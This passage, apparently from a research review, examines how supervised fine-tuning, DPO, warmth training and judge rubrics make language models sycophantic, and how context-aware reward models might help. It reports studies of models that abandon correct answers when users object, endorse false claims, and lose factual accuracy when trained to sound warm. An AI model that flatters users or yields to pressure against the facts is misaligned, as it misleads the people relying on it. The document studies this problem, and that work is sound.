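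The second choice, penalizing all agreement, could make the model much less likely to agree with true claims. Suppose the starting model agrees with true claims 90% of the time, and the reward otherwise neither favors nor discourages this. A penalty of 0.2 on all agreement would cut that rate to 77% at β = 5. The formula specifies how large the penalty should be, but avoiding unfairness to users who are right requires a fact-checker, which the theory assumes is available.

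Computing a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one λ for all false claims. It keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They haven't trained a model with either version. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, and leave open whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

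### Sycophancy before preference training

A gap in reward shows which way preference training pushes a model, but measuring how far the model moves requires testing it before and after that training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* does this for SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, three model families whose developers have released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. It uses SycEval (counting only changes from right answers to wrong ones), a test of agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and the *ELEPHANT* measures of social sycophancy. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

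| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
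| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers.

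The 92% figure slightly understates how much preference training added to sycophancy. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would agree with them about half the time by chance. If we count only agreement above 50%, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 was 83% as sycophantic as the preference-trained version.

The study also scored the training data, using a direction in each model's internal representations that separates siding with a user's opinion from opposing it. Fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average scores, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. This comparison probably understates the effect preference data can have, because DPO learns from the difference between the two replies in a pair. In all three model families, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues'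 account would predict.

Human preferences may still be partly responsible for a tendency to agree that first appears during supervised fine-tuning. Frontier models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had themselves undergone preference training. The researchers could not trace this influence, so some of what they attribute to supervised fine-tuning may be an indirect effect of another company's preference training.

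### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they have measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is answering correctly and then backing down when the user objects. They tested for both in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, using multiple-choice questions.

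They also measure a claim's influence separately from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer), and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, the lead is 1.1. At 97% and 1%, it is 4.6. A push of 2 changes the model's answer in the first case but not the second, although the claim had equal influence in both. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so a finished model may change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight. It will also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

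Every base model showed deference to a claim in the prompt. For example, the base models already gave a professor's view more weight than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each released model on each of four datasets, and the direction of the difference matched the base model's in 196 of 200 cases.

Backing down followed a very different pattern. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. The behaviour was present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at each stage in OLMo 2. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily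 as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would need more evidence to abandon an answer it was sure of.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and finished models from five families in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They inserted misleading cues into questions and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue favoured. Llama 3.1's base model switched on 11 questions and its finished model on about 5,950. In four families the base model's count was below 5% of the finished model's, but Qwen's base model switched on more questions than its finished version. These are counts, not rates, and a base model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer chances to switch. The comparison also covers all the training between the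 base and finished models, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

### More sycophancy from labels that favour correction

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a large effect at the preference stage in OLMo 3 7B, a model that *Don't Blame The Preferences* also tested. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked the model 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

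The preference data penalized agreement with false premises, so the obvious explanation, that the data rewarded such agreement, is wrong. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. These labels are excellent compared with those in the previous section's datasets.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the replies. As a shortcut, the developers of OLMo 3 had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred reply in about half the data, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected reply. The large model is generally better, but it gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so the trained model becomes more like the large model and less like the small one, apparently even in habits that never appear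 in the training conversations.

Reversing the labels on these pairs tested this idea directly. The trained model gave way 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's replies were preferred and 0.6% of the time when Qwen3-0.6B's were, which was far less than before DPO. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected replies matters.

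This kind of sycophancy is hard to filter out. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples and saw no improvement. Changing which models write the responses looks more promising. The official Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic under DPO. Its preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, and GPT-4 class judges chose the preferred responses. When Blank and colleagues rewrote that data with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They studied only student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

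### How far the accounts agree

The covariance theorem still holds, because it applies to any reward, including the implicit one in DPO. But Blank and colleagues' result limits the explanation of where the reward gap comes from. In OLMo 3, a preference for giving way emerged without labels that favoured agreement, so auditing the labels would have missed it. The theorem also doesn't determine the size or sign of the gap in a particular pipeline. If the reward favours agreement by 0.2 points on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.2 on the rest, a model that starts with a 40% agreement rate on every prompt ends at about 35% overall when β is 5. A reward model can therefore encourage sycophancy on a third of prompts and still reduce it on average, which would look like the falls in the stage-by-stage table.

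Earlier training stages also affect how sycophantic a model is when the reward is first applied. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore account for most of a finished model's sycophancy and may make the model more sensitive to a flawed reward later.

The results for OLMo 3 remain hard to reconcile. DPO raised sycophancy from 12% to 32% in Blank and colleagues' test, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% on SycEval. The odds rose 3.5-fold in the first test and 1.15-fold in the second, so SycEval's higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. The more likely reason is the kind of pressure. Blank and colleagues mostly used bare objections, while many SycEval objections include invented arguments and citations, which already swayed the fine-tuned model before DPO. Preference training may have made the model more likely to give in to a user's displeasure without making it much more susceptible to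 false arguments.

The starting rate also limits what the agreement penalty can do, because the penalty only keeps that rate from rising. If the penalty had worked perfectly during OLMo 3's preference stage, the SycEval score would have stayed at 60.5%.

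## Training for warmth and support

Many developers want a model that sounds kind, but few want one that agrees with everybody. In principle, a model can be kind without being agreeable. If a user writes that they have been feeling down lately and that they think the Earth is flat, the model can say "I'm sorry you're feeling low" without endorsing the claim, and the sympathy doesn't make its reply less accurate. In practice, training for warmth has often made models less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of this loss is caused by the warmth itself.

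### Warmer versions of the same answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or preference labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 public conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language. They told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewrites. Warmth, measured automatically, rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

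The tests used 500 questions each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. A regression that adjusts for model and task puts the average rise at 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse-affected models and conditions.)

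The researchers also added sentences to the questions, expressing an emotion, a relationship with the model, or a false belief about the answer.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (sadness, anger, happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
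| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did much worse with sad users than with neutral ones, even when the sad users stated no belief that the model could endorse. In the regression that includes false beliefs, the gap between warm and original models was already 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about four of the 11 points in the false-belief row are extra errors that came with the belief. Sycophancy explains part of this result, but the larger part is a loss of accuracy that also occurs on plain questions.

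### How much of the damage is due to warmth

Fine-tuning can harm a model whatever the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

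As the most important check, the team trained Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. Instructing the original models to be warm also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning for warmth.

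Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the earlier study lacks the most obvious control, training on the original, unrewritten replies. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. On the three tests that draw on the same question sets as the earlier study (trivia, common falsehoods and medicine), accuracy across the three models fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is training on conversations that look nothing like the test questions, rather than warmth.

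This sort of fine-tuning isn't always harmful, since the cold models mostly didn't get worse. But the two controls cover different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones, which may be easier to damage. The unedited replies also came from an older ChatGPT, so a newer model trained on them may pick up the older model's mistakes as well as its manner. Warmth itself seems to do some harm in large models, while in small ones that harm is hard to distinguish from the general harm of fine-tuning. Training a large model on the unedited replies would help separate the two effects.

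### Grading rubrics that rewarded agreement

Warmth can also enter training through the instructions given to a judge. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each of 20 attractive-sounding values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but several rubrics encouraged it. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views" and penalised any that "challenge the user's position". The best replies under the social harmony rubric "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

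Each value had two rubrics. The emphasised one told the judge to prioritise the value, and the suppressed one told it to prioritise the opposite, which usually meant accuracy and a willingness to disagree. The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, and one more with a neutral judge. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For every prompt, the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and the program computed

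advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training made replies with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives even a slight preference a large effect if it is consistent. If seven replies score 3 and one agreeable reply scores 4, the agreeable reply's advantage is 2.65. Its advantage would be the same if it had scored 5 and the others 1.

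After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every model on 3,328 messages, using their grader to judge whether agreement was appropriate. The models trained with emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the suppressed rubrics and 37.89% for the neutral judge. The emphasised model had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and was 3.97 points for social harmony.

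The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It was still growing when training stopped, so its final size partly reflects the length of the run. Compared with the neutral judge, the emphasised rubrics added about two points. That is a small effect for such blunt rubrics, in a model that already agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time.

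Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the 20 values to show the effect. They began with 3,602 values observed in real conversations with AI systems, had a language model estimate which would encourage sycophancy if a judge gave them too much weight, and selected from the highest scorers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, emphasising some, such as "self-expression", increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision", reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but gives little evidence of how often developers' rubrics do so.

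These rubrics act like biased labels. The judge could read the user's message and may well have recognised a false claim, but it had instructions to prefer the reply that let the claim stand. More context wouldn't have helped, but better wording in the rubrics might have. The empathy rubric rewarded validation of the user's *feelings*, while the supportiveness rubric rewarded validation of their *views*, and empathy was not among the five values with the largest gaps. This is only weak evidence that wording matters, because each model's rate has a margin of error of more than 1.5 points. The pairs also set kindness against accuracy (the suppressed empathy rubric penalised replies that "sacrifice accuracy for emotional comfort"), so they can't show what happens when a rubric rewards sympathy and correction together.

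### When acknowledgement helps

Decent evidence suggests that people take correction better from someone who has first acknowledged their concerns. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, studied 30 family doctors in Romania and 334 of their patients who were hesitant about a vaccine. One group of doctors learned a four-step method: ask about the patient's concerns, affirm them without endorsing misinformation, explain why the misconception is wrong, and give the facts. A second group learned motivational interviewing, which draws out the patient's own reasons for change, and a third had no training.

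Willingness to be vaccinated rose by 1.79 points among the trained doctors' patients and by 0.43 among the untrained doctors' patients. This comparison favors the trained doctors, because their patients began more hesitant and had more room to change. After adjusting for starting scores and for patients who shared a doctor, the researchers found no significant effect on attitudes to vaccines, but willingness was still about half a standard deviation higher in the trained group. The trial can't separate the effect of the affirmation from that of the rest of the training. However, Fasce and colleagues cite earlier online experiments in which vaccine-hesitant participants reported more trust in a doctor who gave an empathetic refutation than in one who gave an equally tailored refutation without the empathy.

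Readers of written advice respond in much the same way. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the Reddit forum that *ELEPHANT* drew on, with replies telling the poster that they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote the replies to be more receptive, meaning more willing to engage with the poster's point of view, but kept the verdict. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong among participants who themselves blamed the poster. Rewriting replies from language models added only 0.13 points, probably because most were already fairly receptive.

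In a larger set of human replies, the same kind of rewriting raised the total score on four measures of sycophancy, although 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Three of the measures (validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing) came from *ELEPHANT*, and the fourth was positivity. A developer who penalized high scores on such measures would train the model to disagree rudely.

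More warmth isn't always better, and its appeal fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful overall, and they liked moderately warm versions more than very warm ones.

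Over four weeks of use, users became sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, yet their psychological and social health did not discernibly benefit. These versions simulated emotions and claimed lived experience as well as acknowledging feelings, so the results aren't evidence against ordinary sympathy. They do suggest that preference labels overvalue warmth, because a rater who compares two replies once records a first impression.

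### Comfort without endorsement

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected nearly 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They had two other language models score separately how much each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the user's interpretation of events. Soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Telling the model to reply as a close friend increased soothing by 0.35 standard deviations and endorsement by 0.21. Telling it to reply as a therapist increased soothing by 0.48 but reduced endorsement by 0.10.

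Ordinary raters are poorly placed to teach a reward model the difference between a friend's reply and a therapist's. Participants rated the two almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), and a majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The annotators didn't agree very well on endorsement either, and some of it was surely deserved, since a person complaining of unfair treatment may be right. But if raters like both replies equally and often miss the difference, a reward model will learn little about it from their labels.

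One way to avoid this is to settle the judgement before choosing the tone. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once as told by the poster and once in a neutral third-person version, and recorded which telling led the model to blame the poster more. A score of 0.5 means that the poster's perspective made no difference on balance, and a higher score means that the model tended to blame the poster less when the poster told the story. Asking the models to be more receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models instead wrote their usual reply first and then revised it to be more receptive without changing the verdict, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and both models still became much more receptive. The revision happens when the model is answering, not in training, but the revised replies look like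 good training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had suggested training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement.

Shi and colleagues came closer to training warmth and accuracy together. They assembled 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets that cover the skills they wanted to preserve, and had GPT-4o write two versions of the answers. In the first, every answer was warm. In the second, the tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where the user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The table averages the changes over their three models and includes the warm public chats for comparison. "Honesty" tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

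| Training examples | Factual accuracy (points) | Honesty (points) | Counselling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chats, all warm | −5.9 | +5.0 | +0.60 |
| Task examples, all warm | −0.6 | −15.0 | −0.05 |
| Task examples, tone set by subject | −1.9 | +2.0 | −0.04 |

Training for warmth on suitable examples barely reduced factual accuracy. It also produced no gain on the counselling test, where the untrained models averaged 3.66, so part of the trade-off may have disappeared because the models barely became warmer. Other empathy measures did improve, mainly for the uniformly warm version. Because the examples resembled the test questions, the result may not carry over to subjects left out of training. Setting the tone by subject protected honesty much better than uniform warmth did, but the honesty scores vary widely between models. Sycophancy persisted. On a test of siding with users' opinions,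 the most improved model resisted 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

A subject label is also a crude guide to what a user needs, since a medical question may come from someone who is frightened. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis services instead of answering. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finer-grained reward, whose criteria change from turn to turn with the user's needs, and reports gains on three emotional-support benchmarks. But a reward for empathy still needs a safeguard for accuracy. In a single preliminary run by Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy made a 7-billion-parameter model more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling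 facts.

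## Reward models that are told the context

A reward model can take in much more context than a subject label. Its input is text, so a developer can add a sentence about who is asking, what the reply is for or which qualities matter, and train the model to score replies accordingly. This is the natural fix for hidden context. It works very well when the added sentence is short and relevant, but much less well when the relevant fact is somewhere in a long profile. A profile can also do harm, because a model given a user's opinions may agree with them more readily.

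### Two steps and two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues divide the judgement into two steps. The first is to establish the context, which may mean asking for it or inferring it from the prompt. The second is to compare the replies within that context. Ordinary preference training does both steps at once.

The division also splits the reward model's error in two. Take one prompt and two replies. Let z stand for a possible context, p(z) for its probability given the prompt, and Δ(z) for the true score gap between the replies in that context. Pitis and colleagues take the overall gap to be the average over contexts. With hats for the reward model's estimates,

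Δ = Σ p(z)Δ(z) and Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z)Δ̂(z).

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ p(z)Δ̂(z):

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)[p(z) − p̂(z)].

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum on the right measures how badly the reward model scores replies once the context is fixed, and the second measures how badly it infers the context.

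In the hedging example, the right gap between a hedged and a plain reply was +1.39 on uncertain questions and −1.39 on settled ones. Suppose a reward model has learned both numbers, and a question is in fact uncertain. If the model gives that context a probability of 90%, its gap is

0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 1.11.

The model still favours the hedge, but slightly too weakly. The error of 0.28 comes entirely from inferring the context, and here it equals the bound. At 50% the gap vanishes, and below 50% the model penalises a hedge that it should reward. If the model has only the overall rate of uncertain questions, 30%, the gap is −0.55, close to the −0.49 from ordinary training.

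Better inference can't help a reward model that has learned the same value, −0.49, for both kinds of question. Its error on uncertain questions is 1.88 even if it identifies all of them. Biased labels cause the same kind of error.

The bound can be loose, because the second sum counts a wrong guess about the context even when the gap is the same in every context and the guess does no harm. The bound also shows why more detailed context isn't always better. If the context specified the winning reply, judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as answering the prompt. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the two errors trade off smoothly between these extremes, and they suggest that raters might spend their time describing the context instead of ranking replies to ambiguous prompts.

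Separating the contexts also lets a developer choose how to combine them, whereas standard training always ranks replies by Borda count. However, the labels still won't show how much is at stake in each context.

### Pairs whose winner depends on the context

All this depends on the reward model using the context. To test for that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo build the reasonable preference reversal datasets, in which the better of two replies changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply, which covers vitamins and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, suits a student in a nutrition class. The other, which covers sales and supply chains, suits a student entering a business competition. Every pair appears once with each context, so a model that doesn't use the context gets exactly half the cases right.

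The context is either a criterion, which names the quality that matters, or a scenario, which describes the situation and leaves the model to work out what the user needs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model picked the intended reply.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
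| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 samples of each kind | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The models used the context, but without special training they scored 10 to 15 points lower when they had to infer the criterion. Fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples, including reversal pairs, closed most of that gap. The 98.5% score somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and Pitis and colleagues had deliberately made them easy to judge. On a similar dataset from another team, the fine-tuned model scored 78.7%, up from 67.9% before fine-tuning.

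How much context helps depends heavily on finding the right one. Without context, the fine-tuned model agreed with 77.2% of a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Agreement rose to only 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which reply the voter had chosen. The last figure is an upper limit at best, since a context written with knowledge of the vote can give the vote away.

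Pitis and colleagues also tested a context that said "We are seeking bad examples" and told the model to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would agree with Chatbot Arena voters much less than half the time. UltraRM's agreement fell only from 77.1% to 71.9%, and Llama 3 Instruct 8B's from 72.7% to 69.8%. GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the instruction, with 39.3% agreement, while the fine-tuned Mistral model was near chance at 51.8%.

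So a model may follow the context when it decides between two good replies, but ignore it when it favors a reply that the model would normally score badly. This is worrying for refusal and hedging, where an unusual context can make such a reply the right one. But these models date from 2024, and the larger ones already did better. Developers have since built reward models that accept more kinds of context. *RewardAnything* (2025), for example, describes models that score replies against any written principle, including several criteria in order of priority.

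### Finding the relevant fact

The context in the reversal data contains little irrelevant information. A real user profile might list someone's job, religion, politics and favourite authors, and perhaps only one of these is relevant to the question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can pick out the relevant item.

The researchers combined 18 sets of values, taken from respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences: wordy or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. With 24 conversations, this produced 165,888 comparisons. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. The best of six models picked the right reply about 75% of the time with the full profile, up from 42% with no context. With only the relevant facts, its accuracy was above 99%. That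 score is partly by design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly from the relevant facts. Still, it means that the model's errors with the full profile come from the irrelevant statements in it rather than from ambiguous comparisons.

The models also tended to satisfy the wrong part of the profile. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, with no instruction about which to prioritize, the models chose the style match more often, by 33 points on average. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues gave the models four statements of each kind, so it wasn't because a few style statements stood out among many value statements. A reward model told that someone likes warm replies and holds particular views about family may mostly learn to score warmth.

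Newer models have the same difficulty. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wrote pairs of replies to 2,830 questions whose askers each had a known list of points they wanted covered. One reply covered the points and the other avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models tested, picked the right reply 72–76% of the time without knowing anything about the user, and 98–99% of the time when it had the list. (People rated the avoiding replies slightly less helpful in general, which probably explains part of the score without user information.)

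Standard reward models were less accurate when given the user's earlier questions than when given nothing. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of points the user probably wanted, and gave the reward model only the list. This is Pitis and colleagues' two-step procedure. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a profile, but it stayed far below the level with the true list. Fine-tuning on profiles helped an 8-billion-parameter model in 12 of 15 comparisons but made several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model worse.

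### Learning from someone's earlier choices

People often can't describe their preferences, but their past choices may reveal them. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies on their behalf. Without a profile, the fine-tuned Mistral model predicted 52.8% of the choices. A profile that GPT-4 Turbo wrote after seeing two of a user's choices raised this to 63.7%, and one based on 32 choices raised it to 76.2%. With the user's true profile, the model predicted 80.3%.

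A reward model can also be given the user's earlier choices directly, without a written profile, with each reply labeled as chosen or rejected. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models that learn this way use the labels. They swapped the labels in some of a user's earlier choices without changing the replies, and kept only cases where the swap implied that the user would now prefer the other of two new replies. A model that used the labels correctly should have changed its prediction every time. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had originally got right.

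The models did use the examples. Adding them raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. The researchers suspect that these models use shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked. Explicitly telling the model to attend to the labels didn't reliably help either. The share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another.

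Their alternative is a form of test-time training, which means adjusting some of a model's weights while it is in use. For each earlier choice, the program takes the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, k⁺ and k⁻, and updates a weight matrix W by

W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where v is a direction associated with high reward and η sets the size of the step. In the simplified case that the paper analyses, a new reply then gains reward to the extent that its representation resembles k⁺ more than k⁻. The label has become the sign of an update, so the model can't overlook it. Swapping every label reverses the whole adjustment.

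Reversing the labels in a user's history doesn't guarantee that the prediction changes. Suppose the shared reward model prefers reply A by 0.3 points and the user's history adds 0.5, for a total of 0.8. With the labels reversed, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the model switches to B. If the history had added only 0.2, the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the model would still prefer A. In the experiments, 77.81% of the predictions changed.

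Accuracy also rose. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it went from 53.3% to 75.4% on a dataset with two kinds of user, one who always preferred the more helpful reply and one who always preferred the more honest reply. The gains were smaller with four kinds of user (60.5% to 64.0%) and with 120 users (51.1% to 61.3%). The models were tiny and every user was simulated, so a large model might interpret labelled examples much better. The test is still a good one for any reward model meant to learn from a user's history, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model correctly interprets what the user chose.

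Choices also give little information about how strong a preference is. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better to them, so *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* adds the time a person took to choose, and proves that this information makes it possible to identify a new person's reward function from examples.

### Several scores and a gate

Instead of adding context to the input, a developer can have the reward model produce several scores and let the prompt decide how much each should count. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM this way. It gives each reply 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and sets a weight for each score. The final reward is

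R(x, y) = Σ gₖ(x) · [rₖ(x, y) − λₖ · v(x, y)],

where rₖ is the score for quality k, v is the verbosity score, and the weights gₖ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can then dominate for a dangerous request and count for little in a mathematics problem. The team trained the 19 scores on data in which each reply had separate ratings. They then froze those scores and trained only the gate, on ordinary preference pairs.

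A gate can make hedging help a reply on one question and hurt it on another, but only if some score favors plain replies. Suppose a hedged reply scores one point higher on caution, a plain reply scores one point higher on directness, and they tie on everything else. With weights of 0.7 on caution and 0.1 on directness, the hedged reply leads by 0.6, and swapping the weights gives the plain reply the same lead. Without a score for directness, hedging could never count against a reply, because the gate can lower the weight on caution to zero but not below.

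The term with λₖ corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λₖ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset. This may over-correct when a prompt calls for a long reply.

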